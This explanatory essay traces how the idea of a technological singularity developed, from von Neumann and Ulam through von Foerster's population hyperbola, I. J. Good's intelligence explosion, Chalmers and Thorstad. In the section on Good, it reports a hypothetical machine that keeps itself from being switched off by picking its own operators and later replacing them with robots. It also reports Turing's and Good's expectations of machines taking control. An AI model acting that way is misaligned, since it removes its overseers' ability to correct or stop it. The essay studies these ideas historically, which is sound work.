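# How the meaning of the technological singularity changed, from the 1950s to today

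## What can the word "singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by technology. Writers have used the word this way since the 1950s, but they disagree about what the break would be. Some mean that laws, governments and customs will no longer keep up with machines. Others mean that people will no longer be able to foresee the future, or will no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings and complained that writers often mix several of them together. One of the nine is nearly the opposite of the rest, because it defines the singularity as the date when technological change stops speeding up and begins to slow down.

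The heads of AI companies have recently taken up the word. In July 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, claimed that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). By December he was saying that the world was on the "eve" of it (Ana-Maria Stanciuc, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that it had begun, in a speech he printed in *Import AI 477* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, speaks of standing in its "foothills" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, doubts that any single moment will ever deserve the name.

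The singularity cannot have arrived in July and still lie ahead in December if it is an instant, but the two statements are easier to reconcile if it is a period without a clear beginning or end. Sandberg had already noted that some writers mean an event and others a long process, and that some are thinking of one machine or a small group, while others mean the whole economy.

Meanwhile, AI safety researchers have largely stopped using the term. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, says the word has historically been used inconsistently and prefers narrower terms, several of which appear below.

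### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The usual example is 1/x. Its value is 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1, and 1,000 at x = 0.001. It grows without limit as positive x approaches zero, and it has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is undefined.

A mathematical singularity does not always involve infinity. The absolute value of x, whose graph is a V, has a singularity at the corner, where its value is zero but its slope is undefined. In the study of functions of complex numbers, an "essential singularity" is a point at which the function has no limit, not even an infinite one. In discussions of technology, a mathematical singularity is usually the simpler kind, a point at which some quantity in a model, such as population or computing speed, becomes infinite or undefined.

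Physicists borrowed the word for breakdowns in spacetime, which are unavoidable in some circumstances under general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. A typical black hole has one at its centre, where matter would have infinite density and no volume, according to the textbook account in Lumen Learning's *Black Holes*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), many physicists take the singularity as a sign that general relativity itself is failing, while others hope for new phenomena there, and no strict definition satisfies everyone.

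A black hole also has an event horizon, the boundary of the region from which nothing can escape, not even light. Someone outside therefore cannot see what happens inside. The horizon is separate from the singularity, which is at the centre, where the theory breaks down.

Writers on technology borrowed rather loosely from both. In the magazine *Omni* in 1983, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that people would build minds superior to their own, and that what came afterwards would be as closed to human understanding as the "knotted space-time" at the centre of a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the passage. Vinge's comparison is inexact because, strictly, a black hole is impenetrable to outsiders because of its horizon, not its centre.

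The inventor Ray Kurzweil explicitly used the metaphor of a horizon. In the epilogue to his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that a human brain can perform at most 10¹⁹ calculations per second and that civilisation in 2099 will perform 10⁶⁰, and he asked how the brain could imagine what that civilisation would think. He also wrote that his Singularity would reach vast but not infinite levels of computation, memory or any other measurable quantity. So the best-known book on the subject describes a singularity without the infinity that makes 1/x singular at zero. Sandberg thinks the mathematical association has done harm because it lets people assume that a technological singularity requires infinite quantities and dismiss the subject as unphysical.

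### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether a growing quantity can reach infinity at a definite date depends on how its doubling time changes. In exponential growth, the doubling time is constant. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 1,024 in twenty years and roughly 10³⁰ in two centuries, which is enormous but still finite.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and takes four years to double, then two years to double again, then one, then half a year, and so on. The sum 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... approaches eight, so an endless series of doublings fits within eight years. The tenth is complete about three days before the end of the eighth year. At any moment, the quantity equals eight divided by the number of years left, which is 1/x again, multiplied by eight, with x falling to zero.

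| Years elapsed | Doubling every two years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 11.3 | 8 |
| 7.5 | 13.5 | 16 |
| 7.9 | 15.5 | 80 |
| 8 | 16 | no value |

The exponential curve is ahead for most of the period, so someone who compared only the sizes in year six would pick the wrong curve as the runaway. Comparing the doubling times avoids this mistake. People often confuse the two kinds of growth. The blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, for instance, says that 1/x "increases exponentially" near zero, but its growth there is hyperbolic.

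The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out an argument for why doubling times might shrink, which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that human engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that AI programs as able as the engineers take over the work, running on the computers they design. Their first doubling also takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three. The whole infinite series fits within four years.

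Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion". He accepts that physical law would stop it at some point, since a finite supply of energy rules out infinite speed, but he sees little reason to think human brains are near the limit. A model of this kind can therefore describe the acceleration quite well and fail only near the physical limit.

An exponential curve, by contrast, has no special date, because any stretch of it looks like any other once the scale is adjusted. An author who places a singularity on such a curve must get the date from elsewhere, such as an estimate of when computers will match the human brain. Altman's announcement of July 2026 has this difficulty. He described the change as one continuous exponential without a decisive tipping point, so it is unclear how July differed from June.

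### Five claims under one name

People use the word "singularity" for at least five claims, and evidence that would support one may be irrelevant to another.

The oldest meaning is that technology changes faster than institutions can adapt. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about ever faster technological progress, and about a point past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The claim is about how fast societies adapt. The passage doesn't mention thinking machines, and the claim could hold even if all of a society's machines were unintelligent.

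Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress speeds up along a regular, roughly predictable curve. Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. This claim is in principle the easiest of the five to check, because a forecaster who draws a curve has to name a quantity and a date.

A third claim is that machines will improve machines. The statistician I. J. Good, who never used the word "singularity", argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all such work would therefore surpass them at designing machines, and its successors would do better still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and the process behind it is now called recursive self-improvement. The idea is older than the electronic computer. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) starts with R. Thornton, a magazine editor who wondered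 in 1847 whether calculating machines might one day find ways to fix their own defects.

Chalmers points out that an intelligence explosion is separate even from a speed explosion. Each generation of machines might improve on the last in intelligence or in processing speed without improving in both.

"Singularity" can also refer to the unpredictability thesis, or event horizon thesis, which is the claim that nobody can know what follows the creation of minds smarter than ours. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point where "our models must be discarded". The thesis does not depend on how fast change happens. It might be true of a change that took a century, and a very rapid change might still be predictable in some respects.

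The last claim is that technology will transform or replace human beings. It has hopeful and bleak versions, sometimes in the same text. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes, yet two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence involve enhancing people, either through close links between brains and computers or through biology. Kurzweil, in a definition that Danaylov quotes, expected technology to transform human life irreversibly and called the coming period neither utopian nor dystopian.

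A chip engineer who expects computing power to double every two years until 2056 accepts accelerating change. If she also believes that people will keep designing the chips, with software as their tool, she rejects the intelligence explosion. Her forecast assumes that we can know something definite about the world of 2056, whatever minds it contains, so she rejects the unpredictability thesis too. She may also trust parliaments to cope with the change and expect her grandchildren to be ordinary human beings. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued that the milder versions of the main claims support one another, while the strong versions tend to conflict.

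Chalmers distinguished senses of "singularity" by how strict they are. A loose sense covers any ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one requires speed and intelligence to go to infinity. He used the word in a moderate sense, for Good's chain of machines that design better machines, whether or not it leads to infinite speed and intelligence. The definition in Axios, the moment at which machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, is close to his.

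### Some neighbouring terms

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Chalmers suggests that it should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. AISafety.info notes that a takeoff may begin gradually and still become very fast. A sudden takeoff does not have to involve recursive self-improvement.

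An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Misalignment differs from loss of control because sufficient safety measures might keep a misaligned system under control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws this distinction but warns that researchers dispute whether any measures would be enough for highly capable systems.

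An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Loss of control over AI is one possible source, and experts disagree widely about how likely that is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The main versions of the singularity differ as follows.

| Author | Date | What breaks | What causes the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam recalled him | 1958 | Human affairs in their familiar form | Ever faster technological progress |
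| Good (as "intelligence explosion") | 1965 | The human lead in intellect and invention | Machines that design better machines |
| Vinge | 1983, 1993 | Human understanding of what comes next, and the human era itself | The creation of minds smarter than ours |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The familiar pattern of human life, death included | Very rapid technological change |
| Chalmers | 2010 | The human position as the most intelligent beings | Good's mechanism, with or without a speed explosion |
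| Axios, on the views of AI company heads | 2026 | Human ability to understand or control the pace of change | Machines that accelerate their own evolution |

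## What did von Neumann mean in the 1950s?

The only evidence that the mathematician John von Neumann ever discussed a singularity in human history is one sentence in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote for the American Mathematical Society. Von Neumann had died in February 1957. He had founded game theory (the mathematics of strategy), worked on some of the first electronic computers, and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission in his last years.

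Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's sentence is a paraphrase, though later writers often print it as a quotation from von Neumann. Ulam put quotation marks around the remark just before it but not around this one. He gave no date for the conversation and did not say which of them had brought up the singularity. The sentence appears word for word in the draft he sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957. Ulam warned that he had written the draft in haste, but Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word.

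In the quoted remark, von Neumann feared that people might come to care less about abstract research, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". Ulam turned to the singularity immediately afterwards, so it seems to refer to a change in what people do and value. His sentence about the singularity doesn't mention computers or machine intelligence. Three pages later, Ulam described von Neumann's work on computing and his unfinished theory of automata (self-operating machines), but he didn't connect either to the singularity. Vinge also thought that von Neumann meant normal progress rather than superhuman minds.

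It is hard to know how literally to take the word "essential". A function has no limit at an essential singularity, so the strict meaning would be that history stops following any trend. On the next page, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of the past shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematical method for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. This method cannot extend a function to an essential singularity, so the two images fit together rather well, with analytic continuation standing for forecasting and the singularity for the point where forecasting fails. But Ulam also recalled that von Neumann liked to make ironical comments on history in mathematical language, so "essential singularity" may have been partly a joke.

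### "Can We Survive Technology?"

A better guide is von Neumann's own long essay, *Can We Survive Technology?* (von Neumann, 1955). It appeared in June 1955 in the business magazine *Fortune*, whose editors credited him with "constructive pessimism". The essay does not use the word "singularity", but it is about accelerating technology and its effects on human affairs.

Von Neumann began with the Industrial Revolution, which had made energy cheaper, control easier and communication faster. He thought people had used these gains to operate over larger areas rather than to do the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits had kept the pace of most activities roughly fixed. Political and economic units grew as a result. As long as there was room to expand, expansion absorbed the tensions that technology created, and he called this room a safety factor. By the 1950s it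 was nearly gone, because operations were reaching the size of the Earth.

The limit appeared first in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to be adequate military units. Nuclear weapons then made attack so fast and effective that no plausible defence could keep up. A minor invention might now decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. Von Neumann thought existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

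Von Neumann's main examples of coming technologies were nuclear energy, automation and climate control. He thought energy might be free within a few decades. Electronic machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes already performed millions of operations a second, and he expected them to take on industrial control and economic planning. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that people could deliberately melt ice fields by spreading a thin layer of coloured matter on them, for an investment comparable to that of building the railways. A country that altered the Arctic might also alter the weather of the temperate regions, so he thought climate control would tie nations together more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had done.

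Seventy years later, energy is not free and nobody controls the climate, so von Neumann was poor at predicting particular inventions. But his argument requires only that technologies with worldwide effects keep arriving faster than governments can adjust to them.

Von Neumann did not think that banning dangerous technologies would help. He thought the sciences were so entangled that a ban would have to stop all technological progress, and that useful techniques were too close to harmful ones for anyone to separate them. Military secrecy attempted such a separation, and it worked for perhaps five years at a time. Any country that broke a ban would gain an advantage, so the ban would have to be worldwide. But an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if the world's political conflicts had already been settled. Most important to him, a ban went against the whole spirit of the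 industrial age, and people would accept one only after the disasters it was meant to prevent. His argument is weaker against delay than against permanent prohibition, since he granted that even a few years' gain could be important in military matters.

Von Neumann thought abolishing war would be a much better solution, but he doubted that the will to do it would last. The revulsion that followed the First World War had not survived a serious crisis twenty years later. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", along with new political forms that nobody could specify in advance. These would require patience, flexibility and intelligence. His most hopeful thought was that humanity had come through similar tests before, with varying amounts of trouble.

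Nearly all the risks he named concern war and government: a nuclear war between the superpowers, the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, sudden shifts of military advantage, climate warfare, and political change that comes too late. He thought people could also use automation, among other technologies, for destruction. But the essay describes no machine that pursues its own aims or designs a better machine. Von Neumann knew how fast computers were improving. In another piece from the period, on defence in atomic war, he estimated that their capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which comes to a thousandfold increase in a decade. He gave this growth as an example of how quickly the weapons business was becoming more complex.

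If the conversation with Ulam was about the same worries, von Neumann's singularity was the point at which existing institutions could no longer cope. This is the most plausible reading, though the evidence for it is indirect. The essay also contains a trace of the unpredictability thesis. Von Neumann wrote that nobody could say when or how the crisis would end, and that most first guesses about the social effects of new technology are wrong. He based this on experience with much smaller changes, so the difficulty would exist even if humans remained the most intelligent creatures on Earth.

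### A singularity with a date

Two years after Ulam's article, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Mora and Amiot, reported a singularity in the exact mathematical sense. In *Doomsday* (1960), they fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and found that the number of people would become infinite in late 2026. Von Foerster was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

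The calculation starts from the ordinary equation for a growing population, dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of individuals and a is the growth rate. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and the population then levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the reverse for human beings. People can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature. More people would then make everyone better at surviving, so a would rise with N. (The language is that of von Neumann's game theory, although he had been much less confident that humanity would act as one player.)

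In the simplest version, a is proportional to N. Doubling the population doubles the growth rate, and the number of people added each year quadruples. The result is hyperbolic growth. When the authors fitted their slightly more general equation to 24 population estimates, they got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The typical error was about 7 percent.

For 1693, there are 333.87 years left. Raising that number to the power 0.99 gives about 315, and dividing 179 billion by 315 gives 0.57 billion people. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives 0.58 billion. The match is impressive, but the curve was fitted to a period that includes 1693, so it tests how well the curve describes the past rather than how well it predicts the future. The table adds some later dates. Its actual figures come from *Scientists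 predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) for 1960, Yakovenko for 2023, and the UN projection in *World population* (Statistics Times, 2026) for July 2026.

| Date | Formula, billions | Actual or estimated, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1693 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Mid-1960 | 2.8 | about 3 |
| Mid-2023 | 54 | 8.06 |
| 1 July 2026 | about 470 | 8.30 |
| Mid-November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

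The decimal in 2026.87 corresponds to mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the choice of Friday the 13th was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

It is less clear how much of the rest was a joke. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern (2026) reports from von Foerster's papers that he and his coauthors first planned for humanity to "choke" on doomsday, then settled on people being "squeezed to death". Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, never explained the joke. When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he wrote a withering reply, then learned that the letter was a joke too. Neither MacEachern nor Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, thinks that he expected the population to become infinite.

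"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" acknowledges that its formula has limits. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, and the paper notes that its assumption about communication must lose its meaning at some point in the past. It also proposes that society keep its numbers constant with a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate by about half.

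### Why the fit failed

*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the birth rate has fallen by about half since 1960, although there was never a worldwide control mechanism like the one von Foerster and his co-authors imagined. Women had 3.3 children on average in 1990 and have 2.3 now, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have smaller families. In the equation, *a* was supposed to rise with *N* forever, but it began to fall while *N* was still rising.

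Accounts differ on when the world's population diverged from the curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s, Shendruk in the 1990s and Yakovenko after 2000. They probably disagree partly because they compare different things. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, but the population was then larger than the formula predicted, and the mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still larger in 1994. For about three decades, then, anyone who checked only the size of the population would have thought the formula was working. The divergence was visible earlier in the growth rate. The formula required 2 percent a year by 1977, 3 percent by 1994 and about 265 percent by July 2026, when the actual rate was 0.83 percent.

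Yakovenko, a physicist, fitted the data again and found that a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030 works well from 1700 to 2000 but does not describe earlier centuries. He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. To account for the slowdown since 2000, he replaced the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The UN's figures, which run slightly above the World Bank series he used, had passed that number by July 2026, and the UN (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. His forecast may fail for the same reason as the original, since both rely on a good fit to the past to predict the next few decades.

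Extrapolating past economic output gives a similarly false prediction. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits an even steeper hyperbola to world output from the year 1 to 1973. On that curve, output becomes infinite on 23 July 2005.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the failure to the breakdown of a feedback loop. For most of history, a larger population produced more technology, which in turn supported a larger population. From the 1960s, population growth slowed even as technology advanced, so technological progress no longer sped up population growth. He suggests that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers without more births.

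## What did I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" add?

While von Neumann worried that technology in general was advancing faster than governments could handle, I. J. Good worried about a single invention, a machine that could take over the work of inventing. Once it existed, the pace of progress would no longer depend on human inventors, and people would fall behind in their ability to invent as well as to govern.

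Von Neumann had come close to this idea. In 1949 lectures quoted by the blogger lukeprog (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he described a critical size for machines that build other machines. Machines below that size could build only simpler ones, while each machine above it could build others more complex than itself, and the process could become "explosive". But neither von Neumann's 1955 essay nor Ulam's recollection of him connects this with the future of human affairs.

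The computing pioneer Alan Turing did make the connection. In a 1951 talk that lukeprog also quotes, he thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Turing was describing improvement through learning, and he did not mention machines designing their successors. In a radio broadcast the same year, he dated the danger only loosely, expecting it within the next thousand years if it came at all.

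Good knew Turing well. James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two worked together at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre of the Second World War, and talked there about intelligent machines. It is unclear who first had the idea of an explosion. In 1965 Good traced it to three of his own earlier pieces, the oldest a book review from 1951, the year of Turing's talk.

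### The IBM lecture

In December 1958 Good lectured at IBM on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. IBM printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it is about brains and networks. Good was rather unenthusiastic about Rosenblatt, and listed his main achievements as choosing a good name, thinking hard about artificial neurons and showing that the field needed mathematicians. On the last page of the text, Good discussed what would happen if somebody succeeded.

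Good wrote that once a machine was good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Whether the outcome was a utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing was therefore to give them the aim of serving human beings, though Good did not say how to do this.

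He also had a view on speed. He doubted that any mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, and he therefore expected only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He wanted researchers to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers in the meantime, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. His guess for the arrival of a useful artificial brain was twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means some time between about 1972 and 1988. (He attached a condition, that it would happen within a century at all, and thought this more likely than not.)

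Good's 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, was about adjusting to intelligent machines. In the passage Barrat quotes, Good expected the machines to give political and economic advice, and thought they would have to, to make up for the problems they caused. They would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and they would design simpler robots that put people out of work. Von Neumann had the same kind of problems in mind, but Good hoped the machines would help solve them.

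### The 1965 paper

The famous version of the argument is one paragraph in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of the paper's more than fifty pages. Most of the rest is a theory of how brains store meaning.

Good started from a proposal by the psychologist Donald Hebb, that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a great many neurons that are active together for up to about half a second. Good added that when an assembly tires and breaks up, smaller groups within it stay active, typically for some ten seconds. These subassemblies help to decide which assembly fires next, and in this way one thought affects the thoughts that follow it. What a statement means to somebody is then, physically, the subassemblies it leaves active. Good also suggested a way to measure meaning.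 Leaving out the person's earlier thoughts and frame of mind, which he included, it is

log [P(A | S) / P(A | not S)]

where P(A | S) is the probability that assembly A fires next in someone who has just heard and believed statement S, and P(A | not S) is the probability if they have heard that S is false. The values for every possible A, taken together, represent the meaning of S. A statement that makes no difference to what anyone thinks next scores zero throughout, and denying a statement reverses all the signs.

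Good thought brains store meanings because it saves space. If each proposition had a hundred wordings, a brain that stored wordings would need 10,000 links to associate two propositions, while a brain that stored meanings would need one. Good expected an intelligent machine to need the same economy. He also expected it to be a very large artificial neural network that learned language as a child does, through reward and punishment. Today's leading AI systems are very large neural networks, but they don't use the miniature radio transmitters that Good thought might connect the artificial neurons.

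His argument for an explosion goes as follows, with the steps he left implicit written out.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. If people designed it, it could design a machine better than itself.
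4. That machine could design a better one still, and the improvements would continue until human intelligence was left far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's definition guarantees that the first machine would be a better designer than its makers. He wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the definition leaves open how much better each later machine would be, and even an endless series of improvements can add up to very little.

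The definition also does not show that anyone can build such a machine. The computing expert B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if a machine of ordinary intelligence was possible, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent, but he did not defend the figure. He also responded to a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He pointed out that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

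Good thought it more likely than not that the ultraintelligent machine would arrive before 2000 and transform society "in an unimaginable way", which hints at the unpredictability thesis. He estimated the machine's value from an economist's claim that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He thought a million times that, one "megakeynes", was a reasonable price, but noted that "the sign is uncertain" because the machine might make the human race redundant. He also wondered whether the machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle it when it became obsolete.

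### "Survival" and "extinction"

Barrat points out that people who quote Good's paragraph almost always omit the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and the condition that the machine be docile. Chalmers, for example, ends his quotation with a full stop after "need ever make", where Good's sentence continued after a comma. Good was partly to blame, since his own conclusions repeat the claim about the last invention without the condition.

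Read alone, the middle of the paragraph is a fairly cheerful forecast, but the omitted beginning and end make it a dilemma, because Good thought that humanity needed the machine soon and that nobody knew how to control it. Good says little in the paper about why survival depended on the machine, beyond the hope that it could solve problems created by "microbes and men". Barrat connects the claim about survival with the Cold War and with Good's experience of computers that had helped to win the Second World War.

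In 1958 Good had wanted people to give the machines the right aim, but by 1965 he was relying on the machine to explain how to keep it under control. This condition is partly circular, because a machine that tells the truth about its own weaknesses is already largely under control. People would have no reason to believe the advice of a machine that isn't.

Good grew more explicit about the danger, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) he proposed an association to deal with it. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, he explained that people could not rely on switching off the power because the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and eventually replace them with robots. He concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

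The last change came in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave Good an award and asked him for a biography. According to Barrat, who later got a copy from Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, Good wrote it in the third person and nobody read it out at the ceremony. In it, Good said he now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in his sentence about the survival of man. He compared people to lemmings and thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

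Barrat is the only source for this, though he quotes the document at some length. He calls it a U-turn, which is a little too strong, because Good had mentioned extermination forty years earlier. Good seems to have still believed in the explosion but lost hope that people would handle it well. His reason was similar to one of von Neumann's arguments against banning dangerous technologies.

### Chalmers's version

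Academics mostly ignored Good's argument for decades. Chalmers restated it in his 2010 article so that critics could see exactly which claims they could dispute. He used AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for one more intelligent than any person, and AI++ for superintelligence. The argument is that, unless something intervenes, there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

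| Step | Chalmers's reason to expect it | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The brain is a machine that people could in principle copy, and evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight | The brain might depend on something no artificial system can reproduce |
| AI+ | People can usually improve a method that works, such as machine learning | The method might only copy human minds, as a simulation of a brain would |
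| AI++ | Each AI+ could build a more intelligent successor | The gains might shrink from one generation to the next |

Chalmers called the things that might intervene "defeaters", and gave disasters, disinclination and active prevention as examples. A nuclear war would be one, and so would a decision by people or machines to stop. He defined the term narrowly, as anything that keeps intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. If it had covered anything that prevents superintelligence, the argument would have been a tautology. Under his definition, the machine in Good's story that refuses to design its replacement is a defeater, while a machine that tries and fails is a counterexample to the argument.

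Chalmers considered the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than they are, and every later machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker. The forty-ninth machine is then more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. Good's paragraph is also compatible with gains that halve each time, to 5 percent and then 2.5 percent, in which case every machine still surpasses its maker but none is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than people.

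Some critics object that intelligence is not a single quantity. Chalmers thought the argument did not require it to be one. The argument works with any ability that, as it increases, makes a system proportionately better at building systems with that ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. Other abilities would then improve only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. Chalmers found this correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, so an explosion might leave some of the things people care about largely unchanged.

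A journal published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article. In his reply, he said he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

### Would the gains continue?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) granted, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to the human level. He focused on the claim that their intelligence would then grow quickly by several orders of magnitude. He doubted this, and considered it an extraordinary claim that needs far better evidence than its defenders have offered.

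Chalmers's evidence was thin. He had argued that Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also confused intelligence with the ability to design things, since many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers.

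Thorstad's main positive evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. He thinks machines would face the same decline, because the difficulty lies in the problems and a new kind of researcher would not remove it.

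This objection is serious but not decisive. The number of transistors kept doubling throughout those 43 years because the industry spent enough on research to outpace the growing difficulty. The number of human researchers cannot grow indefinitely, but in Good's scenario each improvement in the machines also increases the amount of research they can do. Suppose each doubling of AI's abilities takes one and a half times as much research as the last, and also doubles the research that AI does in a month. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, progress slows down. Returns diminish in both cases, so the outcome depends on how steeply they diminish, which economists and AI researchers have since tried to model.

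The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a computation can be sped up without limit and the remaining tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole can become at most ten times faster. AI research also depends on mines, factories and power stations, which Thorstad does not expect anyone to make thousands of times more efficient overnight. In his summary he goes further, saying that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion. The arithmetic shows only that a bottleneck would limit its speed, and research that went ten times faster would still be a very large change. Chalmers, who allowed decades, also needs less speed than the forecasts Thorstad makes most fun of. With a new generation every six months, steady gains of 10 percent per generation would produce a hundredfold increase in about 24 years, without hyperbolic growth.

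Thorstad also argues that intelligence lags far behind computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. But this result depends a good deal on the scale used to measure performance. Ratings in chess and Go are logarithmic. In the standard system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had already conceded that his own argument almost certainly fails on some measures of intelligence, even if it succeeds on others.

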